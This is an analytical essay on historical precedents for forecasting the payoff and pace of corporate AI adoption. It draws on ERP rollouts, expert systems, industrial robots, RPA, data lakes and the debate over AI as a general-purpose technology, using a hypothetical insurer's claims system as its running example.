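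Sales per employee were 0.9% higher at purchase, which is indistinguishable from zero, and about 7% higher after go-live. Firms also turned over their stock about 16% faster, but they had no significant gain in profit margin or return on assets. When the researchers allowed for capital and materials as well as labour, they found no rise in productivity.

This design reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it. The 95% interval around the purchase estimate runs from about −8% to +10%, which includes the 7% found later. The go-live group also excludes firms that bought ERP but never went live, so part of the 7% may reflect the kind of company that can complete a difficult project.

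The differences among adopters were much larger than the average effect. Compared with buyers not yet live, firms that ran ERP alone had sales per employee about 7% lower, while firms that also ran supply-chain or customer-management software had sales per employee about 39% higher. Aral and colleagues think this gap arose mostly because firms that did well with ERP went on to buy the additional systems. They found that strong earlier performance predicted which firms bought those systems, but not which firms bought ERP. Anyone who treated the 39% as the benefit of a full suite would credit the software with the buyers' earlier success. The same mistake is easy to make with AI because companies expand the pilots that go well.

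Other studies also found modest or mixed results. Hendricks, Singhal and Stratman (2007) examined 186 announcements of ERP implementations and found some evidence of higher profitability, especially among early adopters, and no persistent evidence of harm, but no gain in long-term stock returns. *Financial impacts of enterprise resource planning implementations* reports no significant improvement in residual income (profit after a charge for capital) in any of the three years after implementation.

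These studies can miss the worst cases, because a bankrupt company stops publishing accounts. Morris (2012), in *Survivor Bias In Firm Specific Longitudinal Studies*, tracked 91 firms that had announced ERP systems. By the end of 2009, 50 still had share-price data. Another 21 had merged or been acquired, 12 had left the major exchanges, six had filed for bankruptcy, and Morris couldn't trace two. The survivors beat the market by an average of 0.56% a month. Including estimates for the missing firms lowered that average to 0.37%.

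Correcting for survivorship bias removed a third of the apparent gain, and the corrected figure is probably still too high. Morris concludes that the bias didn't matter because both figures are significantly above zero. Morris also assumes that investors lost their money in the 18 delisted or bankrupt firms, which would mean a monthly return of about −100% for each, but the worst month recorded for any of them is −69%. Adding 18 total losses would lower the average to about 0.23%. Not all of those investors would have lost everything, so the true figure may lie between 0.23% and the corrected figure.

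Some ERP projects failed badly. The drug distributor FoxMeyer partly blamed its SAP project for its bankruptcy, and the chocolate maker Hershey partly blamed a late rollout for missing its expected earnings by 10%. The average adopter did much better, but the evidence doesn't support a confident forecast of higher profits.

### The dip after launch

ERP rollouts are probably most useful to a forecaster as a guide to the timing of results. A 2002 study by McAfee followed a US high-tech manufacturer that moved all its order-fulfilment departments to a new system at once. Orders immediately took longer and more of them arrived late. Performance then improved along a learning curve, and after several months it was significantly better than before the launch. Changes in order volume, staff numbers and new products didn't explain the pattern well.

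The company McAfee studied made no substantial changes to its processes at the time. This is some evidence against the claim that only redesign brings gains, but it comes from one company, and McAfee measured delivery times, not profit.

After an ERP launch, performance can improve before it dips. *Do ES Packages Drive Convergence?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes Mark Cotteleer's research on one firm's regional units. Lead times improved at first, got worse for most of the first year, and then improved for the rest of the study.

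Economists use the term "productivity J-curve" for a fall in measured productivity followed by a rise above the starting level. Suppose the insurer has 100 handlers who each settle 1,000 claims a year. In the first year of the new system, ten of them stop settling claims to write procedures, correct customer records and train colleagues. The other 90 work at their old speed, so the department settles 90,000 claims, 10% fewer than before. In the second year, five handlers are still doing this work, and the other 95 settle 1,050 claims each, for a total of 99,750. In the third year, all 100 settle 1,150 each, for a total of 115,000. Over the three years, the department settles 4,750 more claims than it would have without the system.

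Some of the early fall comes from how companies measure output. The ten handlers were producing clean records and new procedures that the insurer will use for years, but the department's statistics include only settled claims. Later the statistics overstate the department's productivity, because it uses that earlier work without recording it as a cost.

If the system never makes anyone faster, the department settles 90,000 claims in the first year, 95,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third, which is 15,000 fewer in total than it would have settled without the system. The first-year figures are the same as in the successful case. With these numbers, the insurer should expect to come out ahead over three years only if the chance of success is above 76%. If the gains last for a fourth year, the chance only has to be above 43%.

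A sponsor can therefore use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing project by saying that the recovery is about to begin. The insurer could guard against this by writing down beforehand when the recovery should appear and what to measure. In this example, the speed of the handlers still settling claims is an earlier signal than the department's total. Their speed rises to 1,050 in the second year if the system works and stays at 1,000 if it doesn't.

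### Whether AI adopters show the same dip

The closest evidence on AI comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that AI use reduced manufacturers' productivity and profitability in the short run, mostly at older businesses. The estimated loss was much larger after a correction for selection, because firms that expected higher returns were more likely to adopt early. Businesses that had adopted before 2017 grew faster over time, but that comparison includes only those that survived. Much of this was AI in industrial production, before generative AI became widespread, so the findings are a better precedent for rebuilding a production line than for giving staff a chatbot.

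*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) studies generative AI in US banks and reports a much larger dip, with adoption cutting return on equity by 4.28 percentage points from a sample average of 10.8%. Kikuchi had predicted that large banks would lose more because of their complicated older systems, but smaller banks lost 5.17 points and larger ones 1.29.

To deal with selection, Kikuchi weights the non-adopting banks so that their combined profits track those of the adopters up to the end of 2022. Any gap that opens after ChatGPT's release is the estimated effect of adoption. The banks had no control over the release, but they chose how to respond to it. The treatment period also begins in the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and rising interest rates were straining other banks. If banks that adopted AI were more exposed to those problems, the method would attribute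 the damage to AI.

The paper's sample and its definition of adoption are more basic reasons for doubt. Only 126 of the initial 809 banks had complete data, and 41 of those were adopters. Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter if a regulatory filing contains a keyword from a list that includes "ChatGPT" but also "digital transformation", so a bank that only warned investors about AI could count as an adopter.

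The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Kikuchi estimates that return on assets fell by 0.46 percentage points. For the median bank, with $5.8 billion in assets, that is about $27 million a year out of profits of roughly $64 million, more than early AI projects are likely to cost a bank that size.

In a different model in the same paper, return on equity was 0.42 points higher when banks adopted AI. Kikuchi attributes the contradiction to better banks adopting AI and then bearing its costs. But that model already removes permanent differences between banks, so banks that had always been better run couldn't produce the result. The study is weak evidence for a dip, and because its data end in 2025, it can't show whether a recovery follows.

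### Which AI deployments resemble an ERP rollout

The comparison fits best when a company rebuilds a core process around AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own. If the insurer's system read claims, checked policies and issued payments, it would affect several departments and be hard to reverse once the claims handlers had moved to other work. The insurer should then expect slower service for months after launch and shouldn't treat the first year's figures as conclusive. It should also be careful about promising the board higher profits, since ERP studies found faster operations more often than better margins.

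Even in this case, AI changes much faster than ERP did. Aral and colleagues describe Scientific-Atlanta, a maker of network equipment, which decided in 1992 to buy an ERP system, signed the contract in December 1994 and had the full system running in January 1997. An insurer that spent five years on its claims process would see many new models released before it finished. It might add a manual check to catch one model's errors, then find that the next model doesn't need it. Better models could shorten the dip, but frequent changes could also force staff to keep relearning their jobs. We can't tell from the ERP studies which effect would be larger.

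SAP customers could install only some ERP modules or begin at a few sites. Hitt and colleagues found no measurable productivity gain at firms that installed only the core manufacturing and finance modules, and a gain of about 8% at firms that added the human resources module. *ERP Investments and the Market Value of Firms*, based on 116 announcements, likewise reports higher shareholder returns for projects that covered more functions or more sites. So a small AI pilot may reveal little about what a full redesign would achieve. But AI pilots are much easier to stop than ERP rollouts. A factory that has moved its orders and stock to ERP can't easily go back, whereas the insurer can run its system on a few hundred old claims and drop it if the proposed payments are wrong.

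The comparison fails for assistants that individual employees use as they like. An employee can ask a chatbot to draft letters without coworkers having to change how they work. These assistants have no launch date from which to measure a dip in performance, and the firm can cancel the subscription. Employees had little choice about using ERP, because orders had to go through the system. An assistant is most likely to fail because few people use it, and studies of ERP adopters contain almost no information about that kind of failure.

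An AI assistant can become more like an ERP system without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose most handlers start drafting their decisions with a chatbot, and a manager then removes a review step because the drafts look good. The process has changed and would be hard to change back, but the company never had a plan, a budget or a launch date, so it would have no record of how things worked before.

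The ERP studies also measure whole companies, while many AI systems serve one department. If claims handlers are 5% of the insurer's staff and become 15% more productive, the whole company's output rises by about 0.75%. Aral and colleagues' estimate of the go-live effect has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so it is too imprecise to detect a gain that small. Some firms in their data bought ERP but never went live, and the paper doesn't report how many. The manager can therefore use ERP to forecast how the claims system might perform after launch, but not its chance of launching.

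## The view that earlier automation and earlier AI are the closest precedents

A database stores the claims handler's decision and an ERP system passes it on to the next department, but the proposed claims system would work out the payment itself and submit it for the handler's approval. People who look to earlier automation think this difference matters more than the budget or the reorganisation, so they would forecast from past attempts to have a machine take over human judgement or labour.

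They point to the reasons such systems fail. When a machine takes over work that people used to do, somebody has to handle the cases it gets wrong, keep it up to date and answer for its decisions, and the staff have to trust it enough to use it. These problems arise whatever technology the machine uses, so a rule-based program from 1985 could be a better guide to the claims system than an accounting package from 2012.

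This class also offers something that the IT and ERP records lack, which is data on systems that firms stopped using.

### Expert systems

An expert system applies a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules, to cases such as loan applications or faulty machines. In the 1980s, these systems were among the first AI products that companies used. Forecasters expected a $4 billion market, but the actual market was about a tenth of that size.

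Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications to follow up on an important subset of the first wave by telephone. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

If firms abandoned the systems at a steady rate, they gave up about a fifth of the remaining ones each year, and about 64% lasted two years. The insurer's board could use a figure like that, although the survival rate for all expert systems was probably lower, since catalogues tend to list the ones whose owners wanted to publicise them.

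A forecaster who relied on published reports would have seen a much more favorable picture. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found 440 systems in use by searching the literature and describes tasks cut from days to minutes. But an article shows only that a system was in use at the time of writing, so a system dropped a year later would still be counted.

Gill's findings on why systems were abandoned may be more useful than the survival rate. The causes were mostly that users didn't accept the systems, developers left, nobody managed the handover from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed, rather than that the systems missed their technical or economic goals. If that is right, more capable programs would not have prevented most of the failures.

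There is some reason for caution, because someone who championed a system has a motive to remember that it worked, and poor acceptance can hide a technical weakness. A loan officer has good reason to ignore a program that is wrong one time in eight, but the record may show only that the officer didn't use it. A developer's departure can also cause a technical failure, because the rules go out of date when nobody knows how to change them.

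### Robots and flexible manufacturing

Factories provide evidence of how much the results of automation depend on the people around the machines. In the 1980s, Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School studied 60 flexible manufacturing systems in Japan and 35 in the United States. These systems are groups of computer-controlled machines that can switch between products without anyone rebuilding the line. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Seiko shows that time is money*, the average Japanese system made 93 different parts and the average American one made 10. The typical Japanese company introduced 22 new products a year and ran its system at 84% of capacity, compared with one new product and 52% for the typical American company. Jaikumar blamed American managers for using flexible machines like an ordinary mass-production line.

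The newspaper illustrated the gap by comparing a Seiko plant that could make 3,000 different watches with a Midwestern heavy-equipment maker that made eight parts a year, but the two are hardly comparable. If Japanese firms in the study tended to make lighter and more varied goods, some of the difference in the averages came from the products rather than the managers.

Researchers in the mid-1980s avoided some of this problem by matching British and German plants that made similar goods. *Human Resources*, a chapter of the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Making Things Better*, summarises the results. The German plants were 60% to 130% more productive. Breakdowns of computer-controlled machines were a lasting problem in British metalworking plants, while German plants reported trouble only at start-up. In the kitchen-cabinet industry, nine in ten German shop-floor workers had completed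 a three-year apprenticeship, compared with at most one in ten British workers. German operators routinely cleaned and maintained their machines, which British operators almost never did.

British cabinet makers also rarely linked their machines into one continuous line, mainly because they feared that one fault would stop everything. An insurer that connects its claims-reading software directly to its payments system takes the same risk.

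These studies measure how well factories used their machines, but not whether they kept them. The best source on that is a survey of Spanish manufacturers that ran from 1990 to 2016. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) reports that 644 firms began using robots during the period. Of these, 397 (62%) kept using them, 177 (27%) stopped, and 70 (11%) switched back and forth. Up to 38% of adopters therefore stopped at least once, though some of the switching may be mistakes in the survey answers. Smaller firms were somewhat more likely to stop.

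These rates look much better than Gill's, but they track firms rather than individual projects. A firm that scrapped its welding robots and kept its packing robots still counts as a user. Most firms also reported on robots only every four years, so the survey would miss robots adopted and dropped in between. Firms that adopted robots late had little time to abandon them. The share of individual robot projects that failed could be well above 38%.

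Robots may also have lasted longer because their work is easier to check. Anyone can see whether a weld holds, but a handler can disagree with a proposed payment for years without it being clear whether the payment is right. The claims system is more like an expert system in this respect.

### Who pays for a successful robot

Robots appear to have benefited the average Spanish firm that adopted them. Koch and colleagues compared adopters with similar firms that had no robots and estimated that adopters' output rose by 20% to 25% within four years and their employment by about 10%. Gains in total factor productivity, which measures output relative to all inputs, were small and appeared only in exporting firms.

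In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found much the same in France. They identified 598 firms, among 55,390 manufacturers, that bought industrial robots between 2010 and 2015. Value added rose about 20% more at these firms than at comparable ones, and hours worked rose 10.9% more.

But they found that a firm's employment fell by 2.5% when its competitors' adoption rose by 10 percentage points. The estimates imply that a 20-point rise in adoption across an industry would raise industry employment by 0.7% through the adopters and lower it by 3.9% through their competitors, for a net fall of 3.2%. In Spain, firms without robots also lost jobs and were more likely to close as robots spread through their industry.

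The evidence on robots' net effect on employment is mixed. *Robots and Work*, which covers American plants from 2010 to 2022, found that employment rose by about 15% at adopting plants and fell at others, and that these changes roughly cancelled out across an industry. These comparisons may also overstate the benefits of robots because, as Acemoglu et al. (2025) point out, adopters are typically more productive than other firms before they adopt, and often already on different trends.

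An insurer that settles claims faster and more cheaply could win customers from slower insurers and count that as a success. A regulator forecasting the effect on the whole industry couldn't add up such successes, because part of each gain would be another insurer's loss.

### Where the 30% to 50% figure for software robots came from

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that imitates a person's clicks and typing by following fixed rules. A bot might open an email, copy the claimant's details into the policy system and press "submit". Of the earlier technologies, RPA does the office work most similar to that of the claims system. People often say that 30% to 50% of initial RPA projects fail.

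The figure seems to come from EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016), a guide for financial companies. EY wrote that it had seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". It didn't report a sample or define failure, and it said that companies often called it in after their first attempt had failed.

A failure rate based on a consultant's clients can be far from the true rate. Suppose 1,000 companies try RPA and 150 of them fail. If half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes call a consultant, the consultant works with 75 failures and 85 successes and sees a failure rate of 47%, when the true rate is 15%.

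EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (November 2019) attributed the range to a study ("an EY study reveals") and dropped the words "as many as". The numbers are identical to those in the earlier remark, which suggests that the remark was the "study".

Deloitte, a rival consultancy, surveyed 424 people about RPA in 2017 for *The robots are ready. Are you?*, but the results don't settle the matter. Just over half of the respondents' organisations had started with RPA, but only 3% of all organisations, or about 6% of those that had started, had more than 50 robots. Organisations that had implemented or scaled RPA recovered their costs in 11.5 months on average, while those at the pilot stage expected to take 9.3 months. About 63% said that implementation had taken longer than expected, but that figure is based on only 32 responses,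 so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 44% to 79%.

Deloitte's survey can't give a failure rate because it had no answer for firms that had tried RPA and given up. Respondents could say that they had not heard of RPA, had investigated it, were piloting it or were using it. The low number of large users suggests that many projects stalled, but it doesn't show how many failed, and some firms may have had little work that suited bots.

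EY's account of what went wrong is more informative than its percentage, although EY sells help with these problems. Companies often tried to automate a whole process when the easiest 70% would have been enough, and handling the exceptions in the other 30% could double the delivery time. Companies also forgot to decide who would run the bots after launch. Staff whose work the bots had taken over drifted into other tasks, so the savings never appeared and managers refused to fund the next phase. In EY's example, three common mistakes stretch a project from two to four weeks to 10 to 15 weeks, and such delays often give senior managers a reason to withdraw support.

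### Data lakes

A data lake is a large store of raw data that a company keeps in its original form and organises only when somebody needs it. Data lakes fit loosely in the class of earlier automation and AI because they don't replace anybody's labour. They are a useful precedent because companies have tried the idea with several generations of technology, and many wanted the data for analytics and machine learning.

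*What Went Wrong with Data Lakes?* (Gahi, 2026) reviews 15 years of data lake projects. The best-known number in the review is Gartner's estimate that 60% to 85% of big data projects fail. Gahi defines failure as abandoning the project or not getting the expected value from it, and lists the number as an analyst estimate with an undisclosed method. It is therefore neither a measurement nor a forecast that could later be checked. Gartner did make a separate, checkable prediction that, through 2018, 80% of data lakes would lack effective metadata management (records of what the data are), but a lake without good metadata has not necessarily failed.

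Gartner raised its estimate to 85% between 2015 and 2018, and Gahi takes the increase as a sign that the first figure was too low. Without knowing Gartner's method, readers cannot tell whether it found more failures or only became more pessimistic.

Gahi acknowledges that the published rates define failure differently and does not average them, but treats them as independent evidence for the same conclusion. A shared bias would also make them agree. Gahi's search terms also included "data lake failure" and "data swamp", which are likely to turn up more failures than successes.

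The review's other source is a catalogue of nearly 500 notes that Gahi made while building and rescuing data lakes, mostly for banks and telecoms companies in Morocco and West Africa. Gahi was more cautious than EY and refused to calculate a failure rate from the notes, because that would present recollection as measurement. The notes support the review's conclusion that the causes were mainly organisational, such as companies repeatedly postponing decisions about who owns the data. But the same person wrote the notes, sorted them into themes and developed the theory, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if someone else had done the sorting.

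### What recurs

Maintenance is the most consistent problem. Expert systems fell out of use when their developers left, British factories had persistent breakdowns, companies forgot to assign anyone to run their bots, and Gahi's notes show that neglected operations are a cause of failure that the data-lake literature under-reports. The insurer could reasonably start by asking who will look after the claims system in its third year. If the board can't name that person, the precedents are discouraging.

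Loss of support from senior managers appears in Gill's study and in EY's account, but the robot studies didn't measure it. The evidence on exceptions is limited. EY describes them as a major cost, but Gill found that most expert systems ended for reasons other than technical performance. This may be because firms avoided difficult cases by choosing narrow tasks, much as American factories gave their flexible machines only ten parts to make.

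Gill ranked poor acceptance among the main causes of expert systems falling into disuse, but few organisations using RPA met resistance from staff. In Deloitte's survey, only 17% of those piloting RPA, and 3% of those further along, reported some resistance. Expert systems gave advice that professionals could ignore, while RPA bots took over copying and pasting that few people enjoyed. The claims system would do both kinds of work, so handlers might welcome the part that reads documents and resist the part that proposes payments.

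Automation has no single base rate of failure either. The records measure different things, and even the two with proper samples give very different results. About a third of expert systems survived five years, while 62% of Spanish adopters kept their robots for as long as the survey followed them.

Most of these sources also blame managers rather than the technology. This may be correct, but it is an easy conclusion to reach, because when a firm stops using a machine, one can nearly always say that better managers would have found a use for it. EY also had a commercial reason to blame managers, since it sells them advice.

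### Whether better models break the comparison

Expert systems and software bots followed rules or steps that people had specified, and they improved only when their owners paid for changes. An AI product can improve because its supplier replaces the model, so a pilot that fails in March may succeed in September even if the customer has done little in between. Firms that gave up on expert systems could not expect this kind of improvement, so their record could be far too pessimistic a guide to AI.

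Supporters of this view reply that a new model fixes only the faults that came from the old one. An insurer must still decide who owns the customer records, who may overrule a proposed payment and who answers to a customer whose valid claim it refused. If those problems ended most earlier systems, they will end many AI systems too, however good the models become.

The disagreement is about what share of abandonments better models would prevent. As a rough calculation from Gill's survival figure, losing two thirds of systems in five years corresponds to a steady abandonment rate of ln 3 / 5, or about 0.22 a year. If poor output caused a fifth of abandonments and better models eliminated it, five-year survival would rise from 33% to 3^(−0.8), or about 42%. If poor output caused half, survival would rise to 3^(−0.5), or about 58%. Gill's evidence on causes favours the smaller share, unless many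 of the acceptance problems were really complaints about output quality.

Data lakes are the closest thing to a test of the reply, because the technology improved several times while the companies stayed much the same. Gahi concludes that the "organizational record has barely moved" despite these improvements, and that companies often tried again with newer tools but unchanged habits and got similar results. This is a practitioner's judgement. The figures in the review are incompatible, so they can't be used to compare success rates over time. The evidence is also limited because the improvements in data lakes did not do companies' organisational work for them.

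AI models might do some of the integration work. A bot with fixed rules stops at an unusual letter, but a language model can read it, and a better model will misread fewer letters. Models can also write the code that connects two systems, or match customer records that spell the same name differently. So the claim that integration doesn't get easier as models improve is too strong, and the exceptions that slowed RPA projects may become less of an obstacle.

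Accountability is harder to improve this way. The owner of an expert system could look up the rule that led it to refuse a claim. A language model can write a plausible explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached the decision, and someone at the insurer still has to defend the refusal. Greater accuracy could even weaken human review, because a handler who has approved 200 correct proposals in a row may not read the next one closely.

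Replacing the model also creates maintenance work. The new one may fail on claims that the old one got right, so the insurer has to repeat its tests on past cases. If owners could not manage the handover to maintenance for systems that changed only when somebody edited the rules, firms will need more than a one-off handover for systems that change several times a year.

Gill's survival rate is therefore most relevant to a system that a firm builds for one task and only a few employees understand, and least relevant to a general-purpose assistant. An insurer that stops using a model for claims can use the same subscription to draft customer letters, whereas an expert system for claims had no second use.

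## The dispute over whether AI will spread like electricity and the computer

Firms in every industry are trying language models at once because the models can read claims, draft letters and write software. Economists call something this versatile a general-purpose technology. The standard examples are steam power, electricity and the computer, and each took decades to change how most firms worked. If AI follows the same pattern, the insurer's board should expect large gains that arrive late. Critics reply that AI, unlike the steam engine, can do some of the thinking needed to put it to use.

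### The normal-technology argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for the comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and think it could eventually automate most cognitive work, but they call it "normal" because they expect it to take effect the way other powerful technologies did. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. In slides for the World Bank with the same title, Narayanan says each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go.

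Products take longer to build when developers have to learn from failures in the real world. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, give the examples of travel-booking agents and self-driving cars. Developers have to wait for these systems to make mistakes before they can fix them, and few people want to use them until then. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, whereas a program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

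Organisations move even more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour to help make decisions about them, in fields such as criminal justice, child protection and insurance. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, since nobody can test a complicated model in advance on every situation in which it will be used. For example, the health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

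Organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. An experienced claims handler may know which repair firms pad their quotes, but a model can't learn this from the insurer's files.

In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of these limits lie outside the AI systems, so better models won't remove them. They therefore don't think a disappointing model supports their view or a breakthrough weakens it.

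### What the electric motor did for factories

The main precedent for the view that AI will spread like electricity and the computer comes from Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. He wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) when economists were asking why computers hadn't raised measured productivity.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The whole shaft had to turn even when only a few machines were running. Machines stood where the shaft could reach them, which wasn't always the best place for the work. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shaft. They saved some energy but worked much as before.

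The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But few owners would tear down a serviceable plant to do this, and much of the change had to wait until old factories wore out.

Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity growth jumped in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the jump to the spread of electric motors.

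Narayanan and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly have discussed this history as a lesson for AI. On this reading, an insurer that gives its claims handlers a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shaft.

David's account also supports the other side a little. Fast-growing industries such as tobacco and electrical machinery were among the first to benefit, because they were building new plants anyway. Similarly, an insurer founded this year has no old claims process to protect, so it could take customers from established insurers long before they had rebuilt theirs.

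### How long technologies took to reach different countries

The electric motor is one case in one country, but Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. They used the shape of each country's usage curve to infer when it had started using a technology, since usage is still rising steeply in late starters when it has levelled off in early ones. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags varied widely and were shorter for newer technologies.

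The 45-year average is nearly useless for the insurer. It starts from the date of invention, and AI doesn't have an obvious one. If the starting point is the first artificial neural networks in the 1950s, a 45-year lag ended around 2000. If it is 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, the lag ends in 2062. The average also measures only the time until a country starts using a technology, and people in most countries could use chatbots within months of their release.

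Later work by Comin and Mestieri is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), they found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. Early adoption is therefore weak evidence of intensive use, at least in comparisons between countries.

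### The case against the electricity comparison

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself and progress becomes extremely fast. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), several of its members, including the writer and doctor Scott Alexander, reply that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, but that the most aggressive ones will set the pace.

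Alexander and his colleagues contrast two ways AI can enter a hospital. To adopt a sepsis tool, the medical director has to consult colleagues, pay the supplier, hire specialists to connect it to the hospital's systems and send doctors on training courses. To use a chatbot, a doctor types in a treatment plan and asks whether anything is missing, with or without the hospital's approval. They call language models "near-trivial" to fit into existing work, because people can consult one the way a lawyer consults a paralegal.

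*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay on an online forum, objects more fundamentally that earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI imitates thinking and can act on the result. If so, electricity may be the wrong reference class. The essay also objects to the reasoning behind the comparison. Past predictions of a radical break were mostly wrong, but a forecaster who always argues from that record could never predict a change larger than any before it.

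The AI Futures Project illustrates this danger with a column the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in early March 2020. Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The growthers were right, but this is only one example, and Alexander and his colleagues admit they could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. A fair test would count how often early exponential growth continued, and neither side has done this.

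The objection is also less conclusive than it seems, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that nothing unprecedented can happen. They argue that better models won't remove particular obstacles, such as liability, regulation and the need to reorganise work. The critics therefore need to show that these obstacles are weaker for AI.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be entirely right about slow adoption, but replies that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. That is a reasonable point in an argument about how important AI will be over 50 years. But the insurer's board wants to know how quickly its own institution will change, and the essay doesn't dispute that institutions may adopt AI slowly.

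### Whether AI can install itself

The critics' best argument is that AI could help to remove the obstacles to its own adoption, because an AI system might help a firm plan how to reorganize around it. The claim that AI spreads quickly because it needs no new wiring is weaker, since wiring wasn't the main problem for factories either. Owners could install an electric motor long before they had rearranged the factory floor.

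*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats the speed of AI's spread as one of three main disagreements in AI forecasting. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed and checked it. People who expect rapid diffusion think highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, while competition pushes firms to let them. People who expect slow diffusion think regulation, liability, physical infrastructure and public opposition will delay AI's spread however capable the systems become.

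Suppose the insurer needs 24 months to put its claims system into routine use. Technical work, such as connecting databases and correcting records, takes 10 months. The other 14 go on consulting employees, satisfying the regulator and deciding who may overrule a payment. If AI makes the technical work five times faster, the project takes 2 + 14 = 16 months. Even if the technical work took no time, the project would take 14 months. But if technical work filled 20 of the 24 months, the same speed-up would cut the project to 4 + 4 = 8 months.

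The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of the delay AI could remove, and neither side has measured that. AI might also speed up some of the other 14 months, for example by drafting the regulator's paperwork. The AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligent system could even influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, but such a system would be far more capable than the one the insurer is buying.

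The trading firm Citadel Securities supports the opposing view. It argues that commentators wrongly infer from AI's ability to improve itself that its use in the economy will compound in the same way (quoted in the Offsetting Behaviour blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement*, 2026). Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) likewise criticises writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve human institutions.

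AI companies' behaviour fits the slower view so far. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to adapt its models to their work. A supplier wouldn't pay for this if customers could deploy its product without help. The practice might still be temporary, since those engineers are also learning which parts of the job to automate.

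### Fast sign-ups and deep use

Both sides cite adoption figures, but the figures measure different things. Narayanan and Kapoor separate deployment, when people get access to a capability, from diffusion, when they use it regularly for work that matters. They often criticise a chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. Early growth was harder for those services because social networks are of little use until other people join, Netflix required a subscription, and Spotify was at first invitation-only. The chart also stops before ChatGPT's growth slowed. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently only doubled to about 200 million users.

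That slowdown didn't last, and ChatGPT's user numbers later multiplied several times, but the distinction doesn't depend on the slowdown. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, though only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Dividing the gains by the hours shows that the estimate assumes AI saves a quarter of the time on the tasks it's used for. On that assumption, even a fairly large saving adds little to overall productivity because people use the tools for so little of their work.

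The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could take a tariff rate from a chatbot in a single session. This is true, but then neither the number of users nor their hours would settle the dispute. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that surveys of adults miss AI built into companies' own software and probably miss the heaviest individual users.

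The two sides even disagree about how many doctors use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the American Medical Association's finding that about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The questions differ, and the doctors surveyed probably do too, but a sixfold gap is a reason to distrust any adoption figure reported without the exact question.

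One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples partly undermines their case. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on a given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. The low use had looked like slow human adaptation, but it was largely due to users having to choose the model from a menu. Some of what looks like slow adoption may therefore be awkward design, though a supplier couldn't change an insurer's approval rules as easily.

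### What the five tests say about each class

The record of general-purpose technologies doesn't match the outcome the insurer is forecasting. David measured when productivity rose in American manufacturing, and the board can't use that to estimate how likely handlers are to be using the claims system in two years. His paper also doesn't count the factories that botched their conversion. These studies follow whole industries and countries, while the insurer is forecasting one project.

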